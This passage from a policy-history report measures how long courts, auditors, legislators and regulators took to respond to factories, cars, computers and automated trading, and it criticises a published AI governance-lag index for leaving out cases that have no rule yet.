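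### What adoption dates can and cannot show

Comparing states can show which conditions made one legislature act before another, but not how long workers had put up with the old system, because the model counts time from 1909, when employers' support was already growing. If everything from 1909 onward were the same, the model would give the same estimates whether factories had begun to injure large numbers of people in 1840 or in 1890, even though workers would have waited fifty years longer in the first case.

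The method is also poor at detecting causes that affected every state at about the same time. If national publicity about accidents persuaded all the legislatures equally, comparing states would reveal little about its effect. Germany's 1884 law is better evidence on the length of the delay, because it shows that a government could design and run such a system 27 years before most American states tried. The idea was therefore already available to American legislators in the 1890s.

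### Cars: from a broken wheel to strict liability

A court made the first important change in liability for cars. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. But Buick had sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. Under a rule called privity of contract, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct customer, with an exception for poisons and similarly dangerous products.

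In March 1916, New York's highest court held Buick liable anyway. Judge Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car, and that rules from the age of the stagecoach did not suit modern travel. He also relied on the fact that customers would use the finished product without inspecting it (Drake 2013). Histories usually present *MacPherson v. Buick* as the start of modern product liability, though *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* challenges the view that privity had largely protected manufacturers before then.

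The ruling let more people sue, but they still had to prove that the manufacturer had been negligent, which was difficult for someone who had never seen the factory. Courts removed the requirement in the 1960s. In 1960, New Jersey's highest court ruled for a woman whose ten-day-old Plymouth had suddenly veered off the road, despite a printed warranty that promised little more than replacement parts. In a 1963 case about a power tool, California's highest court went further and made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes summaries of the law, included the rule in its influential *Restatement*.

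Historians disagree about why this happened so fast. George Priest traced it largely to the ideas of a few law professors. Pushaw, who defends Priest, reports that critics think Priest neglected wider political and social movements and the lawyers who brought the cases. Nobody seems to have measured each side's costs and interests in strict product liability as carefully as Fishback and Kantor did for factories.

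### Insurance and the federal safety law

A right to sue was of little use if a careless driver had no money, as steamboat passengers had discovered with boat owners. Massachusetts therefore required every car owner to carry liability insurance from 1 January 1927. The policy had to cover injuries to other people, up to $5,000 per person. Other states mostly chose a weaker rule, under which only drivers who had been in an accident or convicted of an offence had to prove that they could pay. New York became the second state with compulsory insurance thirty years later, in 1957, whereas workers' compensation reached 42 states in ten years. Car owners had no obvious reason to support compulsory insurance, since they would each pay a premium mainly to protect strangers.

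Congress still left car design to manufacturers when Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the industry, in November 1965. On 9 September 1966, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let a federal agency set safety standards for new cars. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968 and required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of striking the driver's chest.

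By then, driving had become much safer per mile. According to federal statistics, deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 4.9 in 1961. Annual deaths still rose from about 13,000 to 36,000 because Americans drove much more. The death rate then rose to 5.5 in 1966, when about 51,000 people died, and fell to about 3.3 by 1980.

The rate fell by about 3.5 percent a year between 1966 and 1980, but it had fallen by about 4 percent a year between 1921 and 1961, so the Act may not have caused the later fall. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers in safer cars took more risks, partly at the expense of pedestrians. In the Act's favor, the rate had been rising for five years before the Act and fell afterward. However, the 1970s also brought lower speed limits and an oil crisis, and new highways had been improving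 safety for years, so yearly totals cannot isolate the Act's effect. Comparing old and new cars in similar crashes in the same year is more informative, since both share the same roads, fuel prices and speed limits.

### Did courts adapt faster than legislatures?

Courts often changed liability law before legislatures did. Washington's legislature considered at least one employers' liability bill in every session from 1895 to 1909 but passed none that were meant to weaken the three defenses. The state's supreme court sharply limited assumption of risk in 1902 and nearly abolished it in 1905. For cars, *MacPherson* came 50 years before the federal safety law.

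But the courts were also correcting rules that judges had made, including the fellow-servant defense and privity, and they sometimes blocked legislators who wanted to go further. Courts struck down early compensation laws in Maryland and Montana. In March 1911 New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory 1910 law, and New York had to amend its constitution before it could pass another in 1913. In other cases courts and legislatures worked together. Between 1870 and 1910, legislatures abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroad workers and imposed safety duties on employers, and courts enforced those laws strictly (Marquette Law School, 2022).

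A court's new rule can also take a long time to spread. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, finds that New York's own lower appeal courts struggled with *MacPherson* for thirty years. Drake reports that leading scholars disagree about how quickly other states followed. Massachusetts did not accept the rule until 1946. Such delays occur partly because a court cannot act until someone brings the right case, pays for the appeals and refuses to settle. When a state's highest court adopted a rule may therefore depend more on when a suitable case happened to reach it than on the judges' opinions.

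*Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations* (Canon and Baum, 1981) followed the spread of 23 new court-made doctrines in injury law across the states between 1876 and 1975. *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States* (Lutz) traced eight and found that the states whose courts led their region were generally not the ones whose legislatures did. For strict product liability, *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2018) found that other courts, especially those in the same federal court region, had more influence than economic or political conditions. Adoption by nearby states had little measurable effect on the spread of workers' compensation, where legislators seem to have responded mainly to who would gain in their own state.

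Case-by-case rulings left several kinds of harm uncovered. Courts could order a driver to pay but could not make him buy insurance beforehand. They also had little to say about cars that worked as intended but injured people badly in a crash. In 1966, a few months before Congress acted, a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors had no duty to design a car that was safe to crash in. Another federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 1968, after the first federal standards were in force. Anyone who argues that general liability law can handle a new technology such as AI with little change has to allow for gaps like these, which lasted decades after *MacPherson*.

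### Dates for factories and cars

The lags below are in calendar years. The collapse of the Pemberton Mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, which killed around 100 people in January 1860, can serve as the first notorious harm. The second row uses about 1870 as the date of the postwar factories in Ogburn's example of cultural lag.

| Start date | Massachusetts limits the fellow-servant defense, 1887 | First lasting state compensation laws, 1911 | Laws in 42 states, 1920 | Mississippi, 1948 |
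|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pemberton Mill, 1860 | 27 | 51 | 60 | 88 |
| Postwar factories, about 1870 | 17 | 41 | 50 | 78 |
| Germany's law, 1884 | 3 | 27 | 36 | 64 |
| Start of Fishback and Kantor's data, 1909 | −22 | 2 | 11 | 39 |

The best date for an enforced rule is 1911, the year of the laws, and 1920 is a reasonable start for a settled regime, since states still run the system. The Massachusetts law was only a partial first rule because it left the other two defenses in place.

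Commercial use of cars dates from 1896, when the Duryea brothers sold the first batch of American-made cars. In 1899 a car killed a pedestrian in New York, in what is usually counted as the first such death in the country. Roughly half of American families owned a car by about 1925.

| End date | From first sales, 1896 | From first pedestrian death, 1899 | From mass use, about 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
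| Connecticut's speed limit, 1901 | 5 | 2 | −24 |
| *MacPherson v. Buick*, 1916 | 20 | 17 | −9 |
| Compulsory insurance in Massachusetts, 1927 | 31 | 28 | 2 |
| Compulsory insurance in a second state, 1957 | 61 | 58 | 32 |
| Strict product liability in California, 1963 | 67 | 64 | 38 |
| Federal design standards in force, 1968 | 72 | 69 | 43 |

Rules for drivers came within a few years of the first car sales, but enforced federal rules for car design took 72 years. Congress passed the 1966 Act ten months after Nader's book came out. That short lag is how long Congress took to respond to a scandal about design, since the public had known about road deaths for more than sixty years.

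## Case history of computing: audits, computer crime and data protection

When somebody altered a computer file in the 1960s, the file showed no sign of the change and the victim often didn't know about it, unlike a worker caught in a machine or a driver hurt in a crash. Courts therefore had fewer cases involving computers than factories or cars, and oversight came mainly from accountants, legislators and government agencies.

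Computers entered business in 1951, when J. Lyons, a British tea-shop company, began valuing its bakery output on a machine its own engineers had built. American companies followed in 1954. At first only the largest organizations could afford a computer, according to Risk and Resilience Hub's *The ISACA 50-year story is one of ever-evolving people and technology* (2019). A Univac 1108 with half a megabyte of memory was still expensive in 1968; *Computer Technology and Auditing*, a history by ISACA, the computer auditors' professional association, gives the price as $1.6 million.

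### Auditing records inside a machine

In a paper system, several clerks handled each sale. An auditor could pick an entry in the ledger and follow it back to the invoice, the order and the delivery note, each in different handwriting. Erasures left marks, and a thief usually needed a colleague's help. A computer processed the whole sale in one run, often without printing the stages in between. A new figure on magnetic tape replaced the old one without a trace, and whoever wrote the program could make it treat one account differently from the others.

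Many auditors at first worked "around" the computer, comparing a sample of input documents with the printed results. This method assumes that the program handles every record the same way. *Nervous System*, a series on the history of data security by the consulting firm BRG, describes how Milo Bennett, a 23-year-old programmer working on the National City Bank of Minneapolis's system, got around such checks in 1966. He had overdrawn his account by $334, so he changed the program to leave his overdrafts off the list of exceptions that the bank relied on. An auditor who sampled other customers' accounts would have found nothing wrong. His overdrafts had reached $1,357 when the computer broke down and staff processing accounts by hand noticed them.

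Auditors could instead audit "through" the computer. They could run invented transactions through the client's program, or read the client's files with separate software such as Auditape, which the accounting firm Haskins & Sells released in the late 1960s. Invented transactions would probably not have revealed Bennett's change, but a program that listed every overdrawn account would have caught him.

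A few people who did this work began meeting in 1967 and incorporated in 1969 as the EDP (electronic data processing) Auditors Association, according to the association, now called ISACA. According to ISACA's timeline, most of the board resigned in 1971 because of other commitments, and the association had to reconstitute itself in 1972. It held its first conference in 1973 and published its first set of control objectives in 1975.

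### From Equity Funding to Sarbanes-Oxley

The Equity Funding scandal, which broke in March 1973, made computer auditing urgent. Equity Funding Corporation of America sold life insurance together with mutual funds and had been inflating its profits since 1964. It later invented insurance policies and sold them to other insurers for cash. Those insurers expected a share of the yearly premiums, so the company had to invent more policies to pay them. Staff gave the false policies a special code so that the computer would not bill the nonexistent policyholders. When auditors asked for policy files, employees forged them overnight. The fraud ended only because a former employee told a stock analyst about it.

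A computer generated the $2.1 billion in false policies, but *Computer Crime* (1986), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, points out that this involved no sophisticated manipulation. In 1975 a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants concluded that ordinary audit procedures, properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud. The institute had an interest in defending those procedures, but letters to a sample of policyholders would indeed have gone unanswered.

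In December 1974 the institute issued its first auditing standard on computers. It required auditors to examine two kinds of control when a client used a computer for important accounts. General controls, such as limits on who may change a program, apply to the whole installation. Application controls, such as a check that a payroll adds up, apply to one task. A rule that a second person must review program changes might have stopped Bennett. The standard came 21 months after the Equity Funding scandal, but accountants had been publishing guidance on computers since the 1960s, so the scandal may only have hastened the standard.

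Legal duties on internal control came out of scandals that had little to do with computers. In 1977, after investigators found that American companies had paid bribes abroad from hidden funds, Congress required public companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. An outside auditor must also test the controls, although Congress later exempted smaller companies from this test. By 2002 nearly all accounts ran on computers, so complying with the law in practice meant controlling who could change a company's software.

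Larger companies had to comply from November 2004, and about one in six disclosed a serious weakness in the first year. Regulators had badly underestimated the cost of compliance, predicting an average of $91,000 per company, while a survey of mostly large firms found about $4.4 million.

### Computer crime: old laws and new ones

People were breaking into telephone networks before most companies had computers. From the early 1960s, enthusiasts known as phreakers made free calls with "blue boxes" that imitated the tones the network used to route calls. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak sold some in the early 1970s, before founding Apple. When prosecutors did act, they could use an existing wire fraud law. Bennett was also prosecuted under existing law, in January 1967, in what BRG describes as reportedly the first federal case about the criminal use of a computer. He repaid the bank and received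 a suspended sentence.

Such cases support the argument in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that general laws against fraud and other harms can usually handle a new technology, and that special laws tend to be brittle. But the old laws had gaps. In 1977 Virginia's highest court overturned a student's conviction for using a university computer without permission, because the state's larceny law did not cover the theft of computer time. In 1988 Britain's highest court cleared two men who had broken into a computer message service, because typing someone else's password was not forgery. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

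US Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977. It failed in two successive Congresses, partly because opponents thought it gave the federal government too much power over ordinary crimes. Some critics doubted that the problem was real. Taber, who worked at IBM, argued that one famous "computer" theft had not involved a computer. Florida passed the first state law in 1978, as Kalat recounts in another *Nervous System* article, and 45 states had one by late 1985.

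In October 1984 Congress passed a narrow law, later known as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that made unauthorized access to classified information a felony and unauthorized access to the records of banks or federal agencies a misdemeanor. Only 8 percent of households had a computer that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2020), so the law came well before home computers were widespread. In October 1986 Congress widened it to cover interference with bank and government computers and crimes that involved computers in more than one state, according to EBSCO's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 (CFAA)*.

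Nobody knew how much crime these laws addressed. The Office of Technology Assessment compared two surveys from 1984. In one, 25 percent of the companies and agencies that replied reported losses from computer crime in the past year. In the other, 2 percent of banks and 3 percent of insurers reported ever having had a case of computer-related fraud. A security consultant with 1,406 cases on file said only 11 percent had reached the criminal justice system, and 18 percent of those had ended in conviction. That makes about 28 convictions, or 2 percent of his cases. He kept the details secret, so nobody could check them.

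The state laws were also rarely enforced. Two researchers telephoned 106 police officials and prosecutors in states with computer crime laws and found 67 investigations and 32 convictions. Many prosecutors did not know their state had such a law. Others preferred the older theft and burglary laws because they carried heavier penalties. This also supports Dickinson, since it suggests the new laws mattered mainly in the minority of cases that older ones did not cover.

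Large federal prosecutions began around 1990. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. In January 1990 he became the first person convicted by a jury under the 1986 Act. The next year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers, not that he meant to damage them. In May 1990 the Secret Service, which had gained authority over computer crime in 1984, announced Operation Sundevil, a set of raids in more than a dozen cities. Agents seized about 40 computers and 23,000 disks but made few arrests.

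Officials were still learning what they were policing. In July 1990 prosecutors dropped their case against a student who had published a telephone company's internal document. They had valued it at nearly $80,000, but the defense showed that the company sold similar information for about $13.

Congress also kept changing the law. CCIPS's *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2010), a manual by the Justice Department's computer crime section, reports significant amendments in the three years after February 2007. In its 2014 guidelines, described in The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016), the department conceded that laws on computer misuse "have not kept pace uniformly" with technology and criminal methods.

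### Personal data: early laws, late penalties

The first data protection laws came before any scandal comparable to Equity Funding. In the United States, a mid-1960s plan for a national data center that would combine federal files alarmed Congress while it was still only a proposal. In October 1970, the German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law, which covered its own government's records and created a commissioner to supervise compliance. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, requiring anyone who kept a computerized register of people to have a license from a new Data Inspection Board.

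Sweden's licensing system suited a country with a limited number of large computers. As small computers spread, officials could not license every list of names, so parliament relaxed the requirement in 1982 and replaced the law in 1998. The case fits Collingridge's dilemma well, because Sweden acted while computing was still easy to control but its legislators could not foresee what they would need to control.

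American laws were narrower. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covered companies that sold reports on people's credit, and the Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies. The Privacy Act created no regulator. Individuals could sue an agency, but to win damages they had to show that it had broken the law intentionally or willfully.

In April 2002 an intruder got into a database with payroll details of about 265,000 California state workers, who did not learn of it for weeks. California responded with the first breach notification law, which from July 2003 required organizations to tell residents when someone had probably taken their unencrypted data. In autumn 2004 the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that criminals had bought records on about 145,000 people. It began sending notices in February 2005, at first only to Californians. Public anger elsewhere pushed other states to pass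 similar laws, and by 2018 all fifty had one. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws modestly reduced reported identity theft, by about 6 percent.

A 1995 directive set common data protection principles across the European Union from 1998 but left penalties to each country. In October 2018 Britain's regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. The fine was the maximum under the old law, and Facebook's revenue the year before had been $40.7 billion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, or about $1.6 billion in Facebook's case.

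Regulators have used that power unevenly. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, and Ireland fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish case stemmed from a 2013 complaint and had gone through Europe's highest court twice. The campaign group noyb, whose founder made that complaint, calculated that about 1.3 percent of cases before European regulators from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. Many complaints are minor or end in a settlement, so this does not by itself prove neglect. But the Irish case took ten years from complaint to penalty, which is slow even for a regulator with a strong law.

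### The 2010 crash: trading halts in five weeks, an audit trail in fourteen years

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped turn a falling American stock market into a brief collapse. Nearly $1 trillion in value disappeared and mostly returned within the hour, while some shares traded for pennies and others for $100,000. Exchanges already had rules, adopted after the crash of October 1987, that stopped trading across the whole market if the Dow Jones index fell 10 percent, but it fell at most 9.2 percent that day.

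The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new rules on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. A stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes would stop trading everywhere for five minutes. The rules at first covered only companies in the S&P 500 index, as a trial until December (SEC, 2010). In September the SEC extended them to about 1,000 companies and some exchange-traded funds (SEC, 2010).

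These halts were a temporary fix. A lasting system blocks trades outside a moving price band before they happen. It was approved as a trial on 31 May 2012 and permanently on 11 April 2019, according to the LULD Plan, the exchanges' body that runs it. It began operating in April 2013. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites research by the agency's economists that found it reduced extreme price swings more than the first halts had. The system needed repairs after a turbulent morning in August 2015 exposed faults in how halted stocks reopened.

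The halts could limit another crash, but the SEC still had to work out what had caused the first one. Schiffrin (2025), in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, written for an advocacy group, says that the SEC took months to reconstruct the day, largely because it lacked data. The SEC's own *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) is consistent with this. It describes separate systems dating from the late 1980s, 1996 and 2000, which staff could combine only through slow, error-prone work.

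The SEC proposed a single record of every order on 26 May 2010, two weeks before it approved the halts, so inattention does not explain why the audit trail took longer. The SEC's final rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), ordered the exchanges to design a system that would follow each order in stocks and options from origin to execution or cancellation. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The first contractor missed its deadline and lost the job in 2019, and the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the delays that year, *Oversight of the Status of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2019). Brokers began reporting stock orders in June 2020 and customer details in July 2022, according to *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, a guide from the trade association SIFMA. On 15 July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the audit trail was complete,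 14 years and two months after the crash and about 150 times as long as the first halts had taken.

Exchanges already knew how to stop trading, so they had to agree on little more than a trigger for the halts. For the audit trail, competing exchanges had to share a database and thousands of brokers had to change their systems, and the two groups fought over who should pay. In 2016 the SEC expected running costs of about $56 million a year, but the 2025 budget was $248 million.

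To protect privacy, the SEC removed Social Security numbers, names, addresses and birth years from the audit trail between 2020 and January 2026, so investigators still use an older system to identify customers. The audit trail also leaves out futures, although the official inquiry into the 2010 crash assigned a central role to a large sale of stock-index futures.

The arrangement is changing again. In August 2026, SEC Chair Atkins told the exchanges that the SEC should take over the system, though probably not before late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The agency formally proposed this on 20 November, and under the proposal Congress would pay for the system instead of the industry (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control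 of Trade Data*).

### Extending an existing job

Several of the quickest responses came from institutions that only had to extend work they already did. Accountants already had a standards body, which acted within two years of Equity Funding. The Federal Trade Commission, founded in 1914, used the 1970 credit reporting law to win $15 million from ChoicePoint less than a year after the breach became public. The SEC's trading halts are the clearest case, because the agency's second response to the same crash needed new machinery and took far longer.

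Existing institutions also apply their old habits to a new technology. The Secret Service already knew how to raid suspects and seize evidence, but that did not prepare prosecutors to judge what a stolen file was worth. European data protection shows that a new agency can start quickly. Hesse and Sweden created data protection agencies without a disaster to prompt them, though decades passed before European regulators could impose fines large enough to matter to a large company.

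### Start and end dates

Computing has no single arrival date because it kept becoming a different technology. The federal hacking law came 33 years after the first business computers but only three years after the IBM personal computer of 1981, and about a decade before most people had heard of the internet. About half of American homes had a computer by 2000, 16 years after the law. New forms of computing also made new harms possible. Morris's program, for example, needed a network, whereas the Equity Funding fraud needed only a mainframe. A long lag measured from 1951 may therefore include many years when the harm was hardly possible, so lags measured from a notorious harm are more informative.

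The table gives lags in years, with the event that ends each one.

| Strand and start date | First rule | Enforced rule | Settled regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, from first business computers, 1951 | 23 (auditing standard, 1974) | 53 (Sarbanes-Oxley control reports, 2004) | 56 (revised audit rules, 2007) |
| Audit, from Equity Funding, 1973 | 1 | 31 | 34 |
| Computer crime, from first business computers, 1951 | 27 (Florida, 1978) | 39 (Morris conviction and federal raids, 1990) | 57 (last major amendment, 2008) |
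| Computer crime, from the Minneapolis bank case, 1966 | 12 | 24 | 42 |
| European data protection, from first business computers, 1951 | 19 (Hesse, 1970) | 22 (Swedish licensing, 1973) | 47 (directive in force, 1998) |
| Breach notification, from California's payroll breach, 2002 | 1 (California, 2003) | No clear date | Not yet (last state acted in 2018) |
| Trading halts, from the crash of May 2010 | 0.1 (June 2010) | 0.1 (June 2010) | 2.9 (price bands, April 2013) |
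| Trading audit trail, from the crash of May 2010 | 2.2 (SEC rule, July 2012) | 10.1 (first broker reports, June 2020); 14.2 (complete, July 2024) | Not yet |

The choice of end date matters most for European data protection. The lag is 22 years if Sweden's licenses count as the enforced rule. If only fines large enough to trouble a multinational company counted, the end date would be France's 2019 fine against Google, and the lag would be 68 years.

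## Comparisons across technologies: how long the lag has been

Across ten cases, from steamboats to computers, the median lag between first commercial use and an enforced rule is about 30 years. Reasonable changes to the dates and the choice of cases give medians from 17 to 41 years. New York's fire insurers were approving electrical installations three years after the city's first power station opened, while American officials began enforcing rules on car design 72 years after the first car sales.

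### Earlier attempts to measure the lag

A set of informal notes from June 2013, written to find out how fast governments might respond to AI, is one of the few attempts to compare lags across technologies. The notes report that almost all the research concerned industries that were already heavily regulated. In 1979, for example, the economist Ippolito found that car insurers took 11 months to change their prices in states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it. The ten-month difference measures how much regulation delayed the insurers, not how long oversight institutions took to adapt to a new technology.

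The notes also include some direct estimates of the lag. About two decades separated the first phone phreaks of the 1960s from the federal hacking laws of the 1980s. Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011, six years after several vehicles completed a desert race without drivers. These lags measure different things, because the hacking laws prohibited an activity and Nevada's law mainly permitted one. The notes also include a forecast that there would be no significant regulation of high-speed trading for years, although price bands on American exchanges had started two months earlier. The bands limit price swings, not trading speed, so whether the forecast was wrong depends on what counts as regulating the technology.

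Kolacz and Quintavalla (2018), in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, compared money, windmills and data storage over a much longer period. Dutch farmers drained their land with windmills that lifted water into a shared basin. In 1444 the water authority of Delfland decreed that the mills would run whenever there was enough wind. As mills multiplied, the basin threatened to flood the surrounding farms, and people on high and low ground fought over the water level. The authority fixed the level in 1562, 118 years after its first decree. The Netherlands began a large wind turbine program in the 1970s, and environmental rules followed within a few years.

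Kolacz and Quintavalla conclude, without claiming to settle the question, that law responds more to social change, such as the widespread use of a device, than to the invention itself. Their example of land registers fits this view, because states had kept registers since ancient Rome but Prussia standardized its own by law only in 1867 and 1872. However, they chose innovations that had led to regulation and excluded laws passed out of fear of a new technology. Their sample was therefore unlikely to include rules that came before widespread use. Connecticut, for example, regulated aircraft before the first airline flew, and New York's insurers wrote electrical rules more than 40 years before half of American homes had electricity.

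Newer datasets cover the spread of technology much better than its oversight. Tankwa and Vazquez Bassat (2025), in *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)*, record adoption in 292 territories over three centuries. Nobody appears to have built a matching dataset of when rules for each technology were first made and when they were enforced.

### Ten lags in one table

The table gives each lag in years from first commercial use, with the end year in brackets. Lags are differences between calendar years, so aviation's 13.5 years to an enforced federal rule appears as 13.

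| Case and start date | Institution | First rule | Enforced rule | Settled regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, 1812 | Regulation | 14 (1826) | 41 (1853) | 41 (1853) |
| Electrical wiring, 1880 | Regulation | 4 (1884) | 9 (1889) | 17 (1897) |
| Car safety, 1896 | Regulation | 5 (1901) | 72 (1968) | 72 (1968) |
| Aviation, 1914 | Regulation | −3 (1911) | 13 (1927) | 26 (1940) |
| Computer crime, 1951 | Regulation | 27 (1978) | 39 (1990) | 57 (2008) |
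| Personal data in Europe, 1951 | Regulation | 19 (1970) | 22 (1973) | 47 (1998) |
| Computerized accounts, 1951 | Audit | 23 (1974) | 53 (2004) | 56 (2007) |
| Electrical wiring, 1880 | Insurance | 1 (1881) | 3 (1883) | 17 (1897) |
| Factory accidents, about 1870 | Liability | 17 (1887) | 41 (1911) | 50 (1920) |
| Car defects, 1896 | Liability | 20 (1916) | 20 (1916) | 67 (1963) |

Several entries involve a judgment. American factories are much older than 1870, but I used that date because it is roughly when factory work became common. For cars, the first rule is a speed limit and the enforced rule is the set of federal design standards. Police presumably enforced some speed limits long before 1968, but those limits did not address steering columns that killed drivers in a crash. For car defects, the first and enforced rules share a date because a court that recognizes a manufacturer's duty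 can award damages at once. Factory boilers and automated trading are missing because neither has a clear first commercial use. State control of power companies is also missing. Including it would add lags of 7 years until a first rule and 55 years until the federal act on holding companies.

The ten lags to an enforced rule are 3, 9, 13, 20, 22, 39, 41, 41, 53 and 72 years. Their median is 30.5 years, halfway between 22 and 39. The other medians are below, with ranges in brackets.

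| Institution | First rule | Enforced rule | Settled regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (6 cases) | 9.5 (−3 to 27) | 30.5 (9 to 72) | 44 (17 to 72) |
| Audit (1 case) | 23 | 53 | 56 |
| Liability and insurance (3 cases) | 17 (1 to 20) | 20 (3 to 41) | 50 (17 to 67) |
| All ten | 15.5 (−3 to 27) | 30.5 (3 to 72) | 48.5 (17 to 72) |

Liability and insurance seem to produce an enforced rule about ten years sooner than regulation does, but this difference depends on one case. Their median lag of 20 years is the lag for car defects. If the enforced rule for cars were instead compulsory insurance in Massachusetts, which began in 1927, that lag would be 31 years and the difference would disappear. The single audit case is weak evidence about audits in general.

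### Leaving out unfinished cases

Every case in the table eventually reached all three end dates. The table excludes technologies that still have no enforced rule, because their lag cannot be measured yet. Leaving them out makes oversight look faster than it is.

Suppose five technologies went on sale 40 years ago. Three got their first rule after 6, 12 and 20 years, and the other two still have none. The median lag for the three with rules is 12 years. But the other two have lags of at least 40 years, and including them raises the median to 20 years.

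A sixth technology that went on sale only 10 years ago and has no rule yet is harder to place, because its lag could turn out to be 11 years or 60. Statisticians count such a case only for as long as they have observed it. Each time a technology gets a rule, they multiply the share still waiting by the fraction of the observed cases that did not get one:

- After 6 years, five of six are still waiting: 5/6 = 83 percent.
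- After 12 years, the newest technology is no longer under observation, and three of the other four are still waiting: 83 × 3/4 = 62.5 percent.
- After 20 years, two of three are still waiting: 62.5 × 2/3 = 42 percent.

The share falls below half at 20 years, so the median is again 20.

Measuring lag only among laws that led to agency action can make regulation look much faster than it was. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) found 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the U.S. Interior Department new power to make rules, and looked for the resulting rules up to 1990. Among laws that led to a proposed rule, the median time to the proposal was 1.7 years, but 230 of the 390 laws (59 percent) led to no final rule at all. The share was almost the same among laws passed by 1980, which had at least a decade to produce a rule, so recent laws do not explain it.

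Many of those laws only allowed the department to make a rule, so not making one was not necessarily a failure. But in 72 cases Congress ordered a rule, and only 45 of these laws produced one. The median wait for all 72 laws is roughly the time by which 36 of them had a rule. Since 36 is 80 percent of 45, that is when 80 percent of the successful laws had their rule.

The same problem undermines a "governance lag index" that Failure First, a project on the safety of AI-controlled robots, published on its own website. The index covers 90 AI failures and vulnerabilities from 2013 to early 2026, and measures the time from the first public documentation of each problem until some authority could enforce a rule against it. The reported median of 5.6 years comes from the nine events for which such a rule existed. The other 81 had no enforceable rule yet, so the median for all 90 is unknown, and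 some of those 81 are too recent to show whether the response is slow.

Failure First also compares its median with the 12 to 36 months that regulators take over a new type of aircraft, but those months measure how long regulation delays the aircraft. The comparable figure is the 13 years that American aviation went without enforced federal rules. Neither the index's median nor its comparison with other industries is a sound basis for estimating the lag.

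Studies of how laws spread from state to state have similar trouble. In the database described in *US State Policy Adoption (SPID)* (Boehmke, Brockway, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018), the average policy reached only 24 of the 50 states. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) point out in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* that researchers usually study policies that many states adopted, often before the spread is complete. An influential analysis of state lotteries stopped in 1986, when 27 states had lotteries, but 44 had them by 2013. When Mallinson and Jansa repeated the standard analysis for 83 widely adopted policies, gradually extending the period covered, the size, direction and statistical significance of the results changed. Fishback and Kantor's study of workers' compensation is less exposed to this problem because 44 of its 48 states had acted by the end of the period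 it covers.

Some states will never adopt a given law, so waiting longer will not complete the data. Statistical models called "cure models" estimate both how long adoption takes and the share of cases in which it never happens, but ten cases from six technologies are far too few to use them.

### Noticing harm, agreeing a response and building capacity

A long lag could mean that nobody knew about a danger, that people knew but could not agree what to do, or that a law existed but nobody could enforce it. The table divides the lag into three corresponding stages. Noticing lasts from first commercial use to the first notorious harm, agreeing from that harm to the law that officials later enforced, and building capacity from that law to its enforcement. Four of the ten cases have dates for all three stages.

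| Case | Noticing harm | Agreeing a response | Building capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 4 (1812–1816) | 36 (1816–1852) | 1 (1852–1853) |
| Car design | 3 (1896–1899) | 67 (1899–1966) | 2 (1966–1968) |
| Computerized accounts | 22 (1951–1973) | 29 (1973–2002) | 2 (2002–2004) |
| Computer crime | 15 (1951–1966) | 20 (1966–1986) | 4 (1986–1990) |
| Total | 44 | 152 | 9 |

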